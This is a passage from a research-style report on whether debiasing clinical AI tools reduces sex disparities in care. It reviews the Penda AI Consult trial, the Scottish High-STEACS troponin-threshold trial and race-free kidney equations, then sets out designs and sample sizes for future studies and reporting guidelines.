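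In one failure, the tool did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Gender-swap tests usually leave out cases like this. One case is not enough to tell whether the tool was worse for women, and the review's main table divides the results by age but not by sex.

### The randomised trial

The same network then ran a randomised trial of the newer version. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomised because it assigned clinicians instead of individual patients.

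The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know each patient's group decided whether each reported event counted.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the notes were again better with the tool. The odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but is also compatible with no benefit.

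Clinicians did not act on some of the good advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72%.

The tool also had little room to improve care at these clinics. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without it, most patients had infections or fevers, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. Antibiotic prescribing for fever, a common target for improvement, did not change measurably. Two weeks is too short to see the benefit of better treatment for conditions such as high blood pressure. The trial tested GPT-4o, and a newer model might give better advice, but any benefit would still depend on clinicians acting on it.

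The trial provides very little evidence about patients like Ruth. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55, and about 5% had a cardiovascular diagnosis. The researchers also excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, while the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, but the likely cause is that the clinics supplied different shares of the two patient groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

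If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because they see sicker patients, a group with more patients from those clinics will look worse whatever tool it uses. Here is an example with two clinics and invented numbers:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
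| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because three-quarters of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The analysis of the real trial adjusts for such differences by estimating a separate baseline for each clinic and each clinician.

Randomisation should even out such differences on average, but with only 103 clinicians in 16 clinics, an imbalance is unsurprising. The adjusted figure, which the researchers used for their main result, is the better guide. It implies about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

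The estimated effect favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across all clinics. A clinic with few failures has little data of its own, so its estimate will tend to agree with the others.

### What the trial can show about women and men

Female patients made up 56% of those in the trial. Agweyu and colleagues report no evidence that the tool's effect varied with patients' sex, age or time of visit. Adjusting further for these and other variables gave an odds ratio of 0.72, close to the original. They had planned subgroup analyses by age, type of condition and timing, but not by sex.

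"No evidence of variation" is a weak finding when there are only 196 failures. If failures were equally common in both sexes, about 110 would have been in female patients and 86 in male patients. By a rough calculation that ignores the clustering, the odds ratios for the two sexes would have had to differ by a factor of about 1.8 for the difference to be significant. If the tool had cut the odds of failure by 40% in men and not at all in women, the odds ratios would have been 0.6 and 1.0, which differ by a factor of 1.7, and the trial would probably not have detected this difference.

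The trial's results are therefore consistent with either a narrower or a wider gap. The trial also compared using a tool with using none, whereas a trial of debiasing would have to compare two versions of the same tool. Both versions would give many patients the same advice, so the difference in health between the two groups would usually be even smaller.

Rare outcomes make the problem much worse. The researchers planned for about 9,000 patients because they hoped to halve treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The number needed can be approximated with a standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

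patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rates without and with the tool. The formula squares the difference between them, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients. The totals below cover both groups and include the extra 50% that the trial allowed because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

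| Effect to detect | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Total patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | About 7,000 |
| Treatment failure cut by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | About 32,000 |
| Hospital admission or death cut by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | About 164,000 |

The last row is close to what happened in the trial, where 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went into hospital. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations with a similar result, in which detecting modest effects on such events required more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial. Treatment failure is easier to study because it is more common, but it counts both deaths and return visits for a lingering cough.

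### Other tools and the outcomes they measured

Trials of other tools have mostly measured steps that come before any change in health. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) found only 11 eligible studies that compared AI decision support with usual care or older software. Effects on patients were limited and inconsistent, while benefits to workflow, such as screening and referral, were more reliable. All four experimental studies had a high risk of bias. None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it, so when patients did not benefit, the cause could have been bad advice or clinicians not following good advice.

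Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder in hospitalized adults*, measured outcomes closer to patient benefit. A Wisconsin hospital used a language-processing model to read hospital notes and alert staff to patients who might need an addiction specialist. The study compared about 51,760 admissions from before and after the hospital introduced the model. The share of patients who had a specialist consultation, the main outcome, was 1.35% before and 1.51% after. Among patients who had a consultation, readmission within 30 days fell from about 14% to 8%.

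The fall in readmissions is promising, but the model may have found patients who were less ill than the ones doctors had been referring on their own. Because the study compared two periods, other changes at the hospital could also explain the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' sex, among other things, so that a changing mix of women and men wouldn't distort the overall result. Neither this adjustment nor the headline results, which combine women and men, show whether both benefited equally.

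*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two kinds of suicide-risk alert at neurology clinics in Tennessee. Doctors saw either a pop-up that interrupted their work or a quieter notice in the patient's chart. They decided to assess the patient's risk after 42% of the pop-ups and 4% of the notices. The model behind the alerts used coded records, not free text, so the trial is better evidence about alerts than about language models.

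Its outcome was a doctor's decision, and the main comparison again combined women and men. Researchers studying equity would have to choose their endpoint carefully, because in many countries women attempt suicide more often and men die by suicide more often. A tool that prevented the same share of attempts and deaths in both sexes would still change the gap in attempts and the gap in deaths by different amounts.

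Note-writing tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the record, affect patients' health less directly. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomised 238 doctors in California to one of two such products or neither. One product cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Saving doctors time does not in itself favour women or men, but the content of the notes might affect equity. If a tool recorded every patient's complaint of pain, it could correct nurses' tendency to record women's pain less often than men's. A tool that summarised women's complaints more vaguely, as Gemma 7B did with care records, would make the problem worse.

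### A heart test that treats women differently

High-STEACS, a Scottish trial of troponin testing, is the most useful test of premise 6, although it involved no AI. It corrected a known diagnostic disadvantage for women and then followed the patients for years.

Healthy women have lower troponin levels than healthy men. The ten hospitals in the trial began with an older test that used the same threshold for everyone, 40 or 50 nanograms per litre depending on the hospital. They switched to a more sensitive test with a threshold of 16 for women and 34 for men. This was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every hospital made the switch but the ones to go first were chosen at random.

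The laboratories ran both tests on every patient throughout, but doctors saw only the result of the test in use at the time. The researchers could therefore identify patients whom the old test had missed before the switch and compare them with similar patients whose doctors saw the new test's result.

Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, reported results for 48,282 patients, 47% of them women. The new test and thresholds increased the number of women with detected heart injury by 42%, from 3,521 to 4,991, and the number of men by 6%, from 5,068 to 5,369. The old test detected injury in 16% of the women and 20% of the men. The new one detected it in 22% of the women and 21% of the men, so the gap in detection almost disappeared.

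The gap in treatment had not. These are the shares of patients with heart injury who had each procedure or started each treatment in hospital:

| | Women, before and after | Men, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) | 18% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 20 → 20 points |
| Surgery or a stent to restore blood flow | 10% → 15% | 26% → 34% | 16 → 19 points |
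| Two drugs to prevent clots | 22% → 26% | 36% → 43% | 14 → 17 points |
| A statin | 11% → 16% | 22% → 26% | 11 → 10 points |

More women got treatment after the change, but more men did too. For angiography, both rates rose by 8 percentage points. Whether that counts as progress towards equity depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. The women's rate rose from 47% to 56% of the men's, while the difference between the two rates stayed the same.

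The new test identified few extra men, so it can hardly explain most of the 8-point increase in men's angiographies. Hospitals were probably doing more of these procedures anyway, which may also explain some of the increase among women.

Before the test changed, 17.8% of women with heart injury had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 16.7% afterwards. For men, the figures were 18.1% and 15.4%. After adjustment, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur, was 1.11 for women and 0.85 for men. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. Women made up 83% of the patients the old test had missed, but there was no sign that their outcomes had improved.

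### Why better detection was not enough

Lee and colleagues give several possible reasons, and they have different implications for debiasing.

Doctors may have undertreated women even when the test result was correct. Among patients whom independent reviewers judged to have had a type 1 heart attack (the common kind, which starts with a clot or a damaged plaque in an artery), 53% of women had an angiography after the change to the test, still fewer than the 73% of men who did. If bias explains that gap, correcting the test does not close it, and correcting a language model that only suggests the diagnosis would not close it either.

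Another possibility is that some of the women did not need the treatments. Only about a third of the extra women had a type 1 heart attack. Many had heart damage from other causes, and doctors have no trial evidence on how to treat it. The women with heart injury were also about seven years older than the men on average, although the difference in treatment persisted among younger patients.

These explanations are hard to separate because angiography helps show what kind of heart attack a patient had. If women have fewer angiographies, reviewers may miss some of their type 1 heart attacks, which would make the low treatment rate look more justified than it is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

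The treatments may also work less well in women. Surgery or a stent was associated with 49% lower odds of a later heart attack or cardiovascular death in men but 10% lower odds in women. Doctors chose who received these treatments, so the patients who got them may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. But women do have certain types of heart attack more often than men, such as those caused by a tear in an artery, and trials of heart treatments have enrolled too few women to show whether the treatments work less well for them.

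A recent Canadian case shows how care can fail after the blood test. *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms* (Favaro, 2026) describes Karen Humphrey, aged 47, whose doctors told her that her troponin was too low for a heart attack. She insisted on an angiography, which found a 90% blockage, and received a stent, but had no follow-up from a cardiologist. When her pain returned, emergency staff repeatedly sent her home because her troponin was not high enough. She eventually refused to leave and had another heart attack while they were monitoring her. Follow-up care might have helped her, as might a lower troponin threshold.

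The High-STEACS results are encouraging for the early steps of debiasing a language model but discouraging for the last one. The sex-specific thresholds did what debiasing is supposed to do, and did it more forcefully than a chatbot could, because every doctor recognises a laboratory result above the threshold as a definite finding, whereas a line in a list of suggested diagnoses is easy to overlook. If a clear abnormal result did not narrow the gap in treatment, a fairer suggestion is unlikely to do so on its own.

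The comparison is limited, though, because the new thresholds make the test account for sex, while many debiasing methods remove information about sex from the model.

### Five years later

Results were better over a longer follow-up, but mostly for an unexpected group. Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, followed the same patients for five years and counted heart attacks and deaths from any cause.

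| Patients | Before the change | After the change | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a suspected heart attack | 29.4% | 25.9% | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.01) |
| Those whose heart injury only the new test detected | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |

More than 80% of the patients in the second row were women, so it is reasonable to think women benefited. But the main report doesn't give outcomes by sex, so the group's improvement could have come from the men alone or from both sexes.

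The clearest improvement was in patients with heart damage but no heart attack. For those with type 1 heart attacks, the hazard ratio was 0.92 and not significant. The researchers suggest that an abnormal result led doctors to keep patients in hospital and look for other heart problems. The typical stay for patients whom only the new test detected did rise from 21 hours to 51. If they are right, the better test helped because it led doctors to take patients seriously, even those who had not had a heart attack. A decision-support system could conceivably help Ruth in the same way, by prompting doctors to keep her in hospital long enough to examine her heart properly.

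Even a real benefit for these patients would have moved the overall gap very little. The new test identified an extra 1,470 of 22,562 women and 301 of 25,720 men. If the change caused the whole fall of 9.1 percentage points, and the fall was the same for both sexes, the five-year rate among everyone with a suspected heart attack would drop by about 0.6 points in women and 0.1 points in men. The gap would shift in women's favour by about half a point, which is worthwhile in a large health system but hard to detect in a trial.

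The follow-up was also observational. It compared earlier patients with later ones, and heart care may have improved in the meantime. The result held when the researchers considered only the months when some hospitals had switched and others had not, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation.

### The trials still to report

High-STEACS changed the test and the thresholds together, so it can't show what the sex-specific thresholds achieved by themselves. Some of the extra women identified had troponin levels above 26, the uniform threshold for the new test, so the new test would have found them without a separate threshold for women.

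Two larger projects address this directly. CODE-MI, a Canadian stepped-wedge trial, lowers the troponin threshold for women at hospitals that already use a sensitive test. The trial is active but no longer recruiting, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn*, a copy of its registry entry. *DANSPOT* introduces sex-specific thresholds in 22 of Denmark's 23 clinical centres. One centre switches each month in random order, and the researchers follow each patient for 12 months, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A study of population and sex specific troponin cutoffs*.

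Neither trial appears to have published its results. Even so, four heart organisations issued a new definition of a heart attack in August 2026 that supports sex-specific thresholds, according to ACC's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026). There is a good case for more accurate diagnosis without the trials, but it is still unclear whether it will help women live longer.

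If CODE-MI or DANSPOT finds that women do better, that result would weaken the pessimistic reading of High-STEACS and make premises 5 and 6 more plausible for diagnostic tools in general. It would not show that a language model could have the same effect.

### When the formula decides who gets in the queue

Changing how American doctors estimate kidney function had a more direct effect, because the estimate helps determine when a patient joins the transplant waiting list. The disparity here was between Black patients and others, not between women and men.

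Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, the same waste product whose use in the old liver score disadvantaged women. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. This made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same age, sex and blood test result.

The difference mattered at a particular number. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated function falls to 20 or below. Consider a Black patient whose estimate without the multiplier is 18:

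18 × 1.159 = 20.9

The multiplier puts the patient above 20, so they earn no waiting time, though they would qualify at once without it. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney, so a delay of a year or two could prevent someone from getting a transplant.

A new equation in 2021 left race out, and in 2022 the national transplant network banned race-based estimates. In January 2023 the network told hospitals to identify Black patients already on the list who would have qualified earlier, and to apply to have the missing waiting time credited. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had received credit by March, averaging about two years, and that more than 2,800 of them had since had a transplant.

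Some of those 2,800 transplants would have happened without the change. Nobody randomised the policy, and donor kidneys are scarce, so patients who moved up the list moved others down. The policy still changed patients' places in the queue without relying on thousands of doctors to change their minds. In Scotland, the new thresholds identified heart injury in women but left the treatment to doctors. The American network required hospitals to follow a rule based on the corrected number and to apply it to past cases.

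The 2021 equation still uses the patient's sex, because without it the estimate would be too high for many women.

Clinicians are usually free to ignore a language model's advice. A hospital could give a model more influence with a rule that anyone whose estimated risk of a heart attack is above a set level gets a troponin test straight away. If debiasing raised Ruth's estimate above that level, she would get the test even if her doctor thought she was just anxious. But the hospital would also be acting on the model's mistakes, including any that debiasing had introduced.

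Past decisions would also be harder to repair. The old kidney equation contained one visible multiplier, so hospitals could work out which patients it had delayed and by how long, and those patients' places in the queue could be backdated. A language model has no single number for gender. A hospital could run the old and new versions on past notes to find the women whose estimates had changed, but it would still need to establish which version had been right about each of them, and backdating could not help a woman whose heart attack had been missed.

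## What studies with clinicians would need to measure

The experiments so far used different models, patients and decisions, so nobody can simply combine their results. A research group that wanted to test the whole claim could run four studies in order, starting with the cheapest, and stop if one failed.

| Study | Question | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Records study | Do the original and debiased models give different answers about real patients? | The answers hardly differ, or the new ones are no better for women |
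| Silent trial | Do the differences also appear during routine care, early enough to matter? | Doctors have usually acted already |
| Vignette study | Do clinicians decide differently, and does the gap between women and men change? | Decisions stay the same, or get worse for either sex |
| Cluster-randomised trial | Do patients get better care, and does the gap narrow? | Not applicable |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar path for AI that chooses heart-rhythm drugs. It adds a small live study before the randomised trial and continued monitoring after it.

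### Testing the models before clinicians see them

The records study would run the original and debiased models on notes about real patients, perhaps 5,000 women and men with possible heart attacks, and compare the answers. Like a gender-swap test, it would have to allow for random variation between runs. If two runs of the original model put different diagnoses first in 9% of notes, and the original and debiased models differ in 12%, most of the differences between the two models would have occurred without debiasing.

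The researchers would then check the changed answers against each patient's eventual diagnosis. If debiasing corrected 40 answers for women and made 38 correct ones wrong, 78 answers would change, but women would get only two more correct answers overall. The notes should come from a hospital whose data the developers did not use. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* warns that a reduction in bias on the developers' own test data may not carry over to other hospitals.

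Next, the hospital would run both models alongside routine care without showing anyone their answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this silent evaluation. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent evaluation of software that reads X-rays, with its output hidden from radiologists and other clinicians.

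A stored record may contain facts that doctors added later, whereas a silent trial gives the model only what the note contains at the time. A silent trial can also show whether the advice would have come in time. Suppose the debiased model suggests a heart attack in 30 women for whom the original did not, but doctors had already ordered a troponin test for 24 of them. The advice could then have helped at most six women. *AI as an intervention* recommends that researchers use silent trials to measure an early result such as this one, which tracks the outcome they ultimately care about, before paying for a randomised trial.

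Researchers would have to settle many of the details themselves. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials vary hugely and lack clear guidelines. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, which draws partly on the same research, also finds no standard method. One ethical detail is what to do if the model's hidden answer points to a heart attack that the doctor seems to have missed. The study plan should specify who decides whether to speak up, and when.

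### Designing the vignette study

In the vignette study, clinicians would diagnose written cases with the original model, the debiased model or no AI. Each case would have a female and a male version, which makes six combinations. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Advice | Correct decisions for women | Correct decisions for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
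| Original model | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Debiased model | 65% | 70% | 5 points |

The main result is the change in the gap when the debiased model replaces the original:

(70 − 65) − (70 − 60) = −5 points

Debiasing adds 5 points to women's results here, but comparison with the group without AI shows that 2 of those points only undo harm the original model caused.

The two models should differ only in the debiasing. Schaefer and Roberts came close, training MOBERT and 1965BERT on the same abstracts apart from the edits. A developer who debiases a chat model through extra training should give the comparison model the same amount of training on unedited text. The two models' answers should also be similar in length and firmness, because clinicians may follow a firm recommendation more readily than a cautious one.

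Clinicians should not know that the study concerns gender, or they may take extra care with female patients. Researchers could describe it as a study of decision support and show each clinician every case only once. Afterwards, they could ask participants to guess the study's purpose, to check whether it had stayed hidden, and then explain it in full.

Some cases should have the same right answer for both sexes, and some should have a different answer for each. For example, a troponin level of 25 nanograms per litre is above the women's threshold of 16 in the Scottish trial but below the men's threshold of 34. Researchers can build such cases from real records, as *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* did to make its vignettes realistic. A panel of specialists should agree on the right answer to each version of a case before seeing what the models suggest.

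Studies need to analyze cases where the patient's sex matters separately from cases where it is irrelevant. Suppose debiasing raises accuracy for women by 5 points where sex is irrelevant and lowers it by 5 points where sex matters. If a study had equal numbers of each, average accuracy for women would not change, and the researchers could miss both effects.

### How many judgements it would take

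The sample-size formula for comparing two groups extends to a change in the gap, which depends on four:

judgements per cell = 7.85 × [sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four cells] / (change in gap)²

A cell is one combination of model and patient sex, and *p* is the share of correct decisions in that cell. The value 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

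| Cell | *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Women, original model | 0.60 | 0.2400 |
| Women, debiased model | 0.65 | 0.2275 |
| Men, original model | 0.70 | 0.2100 |
| Men, debiased model | 0.70 | 0.2100 |
| Sum | | 0.8875 |

For a change of 5 points, this gives 7.85 × 0.8875 / 0.05² = 2,787, or about 2,800 independent judgements in each cell and about 11,000 in all. A study that measured only whether decisions about women had improved would need about 2,900 in total. Measuring the gap takes nearly four times as many because the men's results add random error. Including a group of the same size without AI would add about 5,600 judgements, and getting a separate answer for each kind of case would double all these totals.

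The study also has to check that accuracy did not fall for women or men. No study can prove that accuracy did not fall at all, so the researchers should say in advance how large a fall they need to rule out. With 2,800 judgements per cell and no observed change for men, the 95% interval would run from about 2.4 points worse to 2.4 points better. A study of that size would be too small if the researchers needed to rule out a fall of 2 points.

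The formula assumes independent judgements, but two judgements by the same clinician tend to be alike, since some clinicians are better than others. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when a clinician's judgements are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 when they are all the same. If each clinician makes *m* judgements, all in one cell, the required number grows by a factor of

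1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 12 judgements each and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.55, and the total rises from 11,000 to about 17,000.

In a better design, each clinician judges equal numbers of women and men using the same model. A good clinician then raises the results for both, so the gap between them stays roughly the same. The factor becomes 1 − ρ, or 0.95, and the total falls to about 10,600 judgements, made by about 880 clinicians.

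That is slightly too optimistic, because clinicians can also differ in how they treat women compared with men. If this gap varied between clinicians with a standard deviation of 10 points, the study would need closer to 12,000 judgements from 1,000 clinicians. Having every clinician use both models would also remove most of this variation, but experience with one model might affect how they respond to the other.

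Asking each clinician for 12 judgements is realistic. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive care doctors judged four practice cases and then 12 more under four conditions, including one with no advice. Recruiting a thousand clinicians is harder. Goh and colleagues had 50, and even Centola and colleagues had 840.

The study would also need many more than ten cases, with every case appearing in every cell, because even twelve thousand judgements of ten cases would provide little evidence about other cases. Most should be cases in which the two models disagree, because identical advice cannot produce different decisions. Choosing cases this way would overstate the effect in an ordinary clinic, where the models may usually agree.

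### Measuring whether a search tool helps

A study of literature search needs other measures. Clinicians would answer questions about particular patients using the original search tool, the debiased one or their usual source. The dose of zolpidem would be a good question for Ruth's doctor because it has a reference answer. *Sex and Gender Equity in Research* (Heidari, Babor and colleagues, 2016) reports that the American drug regulator recommended half the dose for women. Some doctors will already know this, so everyone should answer once before searching.

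The researchers would record whether the results included evidence that applies to the patient's sex, whether the clinician opened it and relied on it, whether the final answer was right, and how long the search took. They could also ask clinicians to rate the relevance of the results, which is the cheapest measure and the easiest to misread. Imagine these results for two tools:

| Measure | Tool A | Tool B |
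|---|---|---|
| Average relevance rating, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Average time | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Clinicians who used evidence on women | 20% | 70% |
| Correct dose | 50% | 80% |

Tool A gets better ratings and saves time, but half of its users choose the wrong dose. Clinicians can rate only the papers they see, and ten papers about "adults" can all look relevant to someone who doesn't know that two trials in women are missing. Saving time also doesn't necessarily mean the tool is better, since a clinician who stops at the first plausible paper will finish sooner.

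Studies should include some questions for which there is no direct evidence about women. Heidari and colleagues cite research in which only a third of the trials that enrolled both sexes reported an analysis by gender. The right response to these questions is to recognise the gap and treat the overall result with caution. A tool that helped clinicians notice the gap would be useful even though it found no direct evidence about women.

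The study should include questions about men and questions for which sex is irrelevant, so that a tool can't succeed just by putting papers about women first.

### Running the trial with patients

The last study would randomly assign hospitals or clinicians to the original or the debiased model and follow their patients. It should begin with a small pilot. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Hill, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong without one. The researchers randomised general practices in the English West Midlands to use software for muscle and joint problems or to continue as usual, and 19 took part. Clinicians used the software for only 365 of 4,268 eligible patients (8.6%). The on-screen prompt for collecting patients' own reports also failed, so the researchers abandoned those reports and changed the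 main outcome to the quality of care documented in the records.

Low use is especially damaging in a trial of debiasing, because the two versions will often agree anyway. The average effect on patients is roughly

share of patients for whom clinicians use the tool × share of those for whom the versions disagree × effect when they disagree

If clinicians use the tool for half of their patients, the versions give different outputs for a tenth of those, and the gap changes by 5 points where the outputs differ, then the average change across all patients is 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.25 of a point. A study would need about 400 times as many patients to detect that change as to detect a change of 5 points. At the rate of use in Hill and colleagues' trial, the average change would be about 0.04 of a point.

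Researchers could avoid much of this problem by running both versions in the background and enrolling only patients for whom they give different answers. Each clinician would then see the answer from the assigned version. But if the earlier studies have already shown that the original model leads to worse decisions about women, using it on more of them is hard to justify ethically. The trial could compare the debiased model with usual care instead, but it would then no longer isolate the effect of debiasing.

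### Choosing an outcome

The choice of outcome affects both the cost of the trial and the ways in which its result could mislead.

| Outcome | Cost | Main risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Time to diagnosis | Low, since hospitals already record the times | It leaves out patients whom nobody diagnosed |
| Missed diagnosis | High, since researchers have to follow up or test everyone | Doctors look harder for disease in patients they already suspect |
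| Treatment received | Low, from hospital records | Women and men may need different treatment, and more is not always better |
| Later heart attack or death | Very high, because it takes so many patients | Small for deaths, larger for heart attacks, which doctors can miss again |

Average time to diagnosis can rise even when care improves. Suppose 100 women have heart attacks, and doctors diagnose 80 of them after an average of two hours and miss the rest. With a new tool, they also diagnose ten of the other 20, after five hours. The average rises from 2 to 2.3 hours, although ten more women have the right diagnosis.

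Measuring the treatment patients receive gets closer to what they need, but studies shouldn't use it as a substitute for measuring their health. Hill and colleagues cite a review of 122 trials in which decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, while the median improvement in clinical end points was 0.3%.

Later heart attacks and deaths matter most to patients, but a trial would have to be very large to detect a change in the gap between women and men. Before the Scottish hospitals changed their test, about 18% of both women and men with heart injury went on to have a heart attack or die within a year. If debiasing cut the women's rate by a tenth and left the men's alone, a trial would need more than 55,000 patients with heart injury by the same formula, before allowing for clustering. The whole Scottish trial had only about 10,000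 such patients, among more than 48,000 people with suspected heart attacks.

The most practical main outcome is probably the share of cases diagnosed correctly within a fixed time, such as six hours, with every missed case counting as a failure. In the example above, this share would rise from 80% to 90%. Researchers would still have to find the missed cases, ideally by giving every patient the same blood tests and checking later records from other hospitals. The people who judge the final diagnosis should not know which version of the model the doctor used.

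### Patients whom two categories do not describe

Comparing only women and men leaves out some patients and can hide differences within each group. A transgender patient's recorded sex may not match their anatomy, and hormone treatment may change the blood levels that a sex-specific threshold depends on. Intersex people are born with sex characteristics that do not fit the usual definitions of female or male, so a single sex field in their record may be a poor guide to their care. A trial should record sex at birth and gender separately, as well as relevant organs and hormone treatment where a decision depends on them.

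Even a large trial would include few transgender patients. If 1% of 10,000 participants were transgender, about 50 would be assigned to each of the two versions of the model. With accuracy near 70%, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between versions would be about 18 percentage points, which is too wide to detect most harms.

Vignettes are more useful here because researchers can write as many cases as they need. They could test whether a model suggests a pregnancy test, and whether its users order one, for a transgender man with lower abdominal pain who is recorded as "male". Transgender and intersex people should help write these cases, since mistakes about their bodies and records could make the results misleading.

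Studies would also need to examine sex together with race and age, because an average for all women could hide a loss for Black women, as Benkirane and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest. But testing whether the gap changed by a different amount in two racial groups doubles both the number of cells and the number of judgements needed in each, so detecting a 5-point difference would take about 45,000 judgements instead of 11,000.

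Before a study begins, researchers need to choose a few combinations of gender and other characteristics, such as age, to analyze. For heart attacks, older women would be a sensible choice, since women with heart injury tend to be older than men with it. Researchers could add results for other groups to a shared dataset so they can be combined in later studies, with safeguards against identifying people in very small groups.

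### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Four sets of guidelines are relevant to these studies. DECIDE-AI covers early studies with real patients (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). TRIPOD-LLM covers research on language models more broadly (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*). Heidari and colleagues wrote the SAGER guidelines on sex and gender, which the World Health Organization has since adopted, according to *The importance of integrating gender differences in nursing research*.

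| Guideline | Asks researchers to report | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | How often users agreed with the system and why they departed from it, errors, ease of use, changes to the system, results for planned subgroups | Users' trust, how understandable the output is, and costs; a comparison group is optional |
| CONSORT-AI | The version, how staff handled its input, how its output affected decisions, any analysis of errors | Systems that keep learning; it encourages but does not require error rates by subgroup |
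| TRIPOD-LLM | The model's version and training dates, prompts and settings, who judged the answers, the effects of updates | Any requirement to give performance by sex |
| SAGER | How the study defined sex, results and dropouts by sex, the reasons for leaving out such an analysis | Explicit recommendations on gender-diverse people, and anything specific to AI |

SAGER comes closest to what a debiasing study needs because it calls for separate results for women and men. If a study reports these for each version of the model, readers can calculate how much the gap changed. SAGER also says researchers should not look for gender differences afterwards if the study was too small to detect them. TRIPOD-LLM calls for authors to discuss fairness when they interpret their results, but they could do that without reporting separate figures for women.

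Researchers often don't follow the guidelines. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma and found that they reported 30.3% of the AI-specific items in DECIDE-AI. Several of those studies were published before the guideline, which explains part of the shortfall. Reporting is better in trials. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that 65 AI trials reported a median of 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, but many left out the algorithm version. Without it, readers can't tell whether a trial tested the original model or a debiased one.

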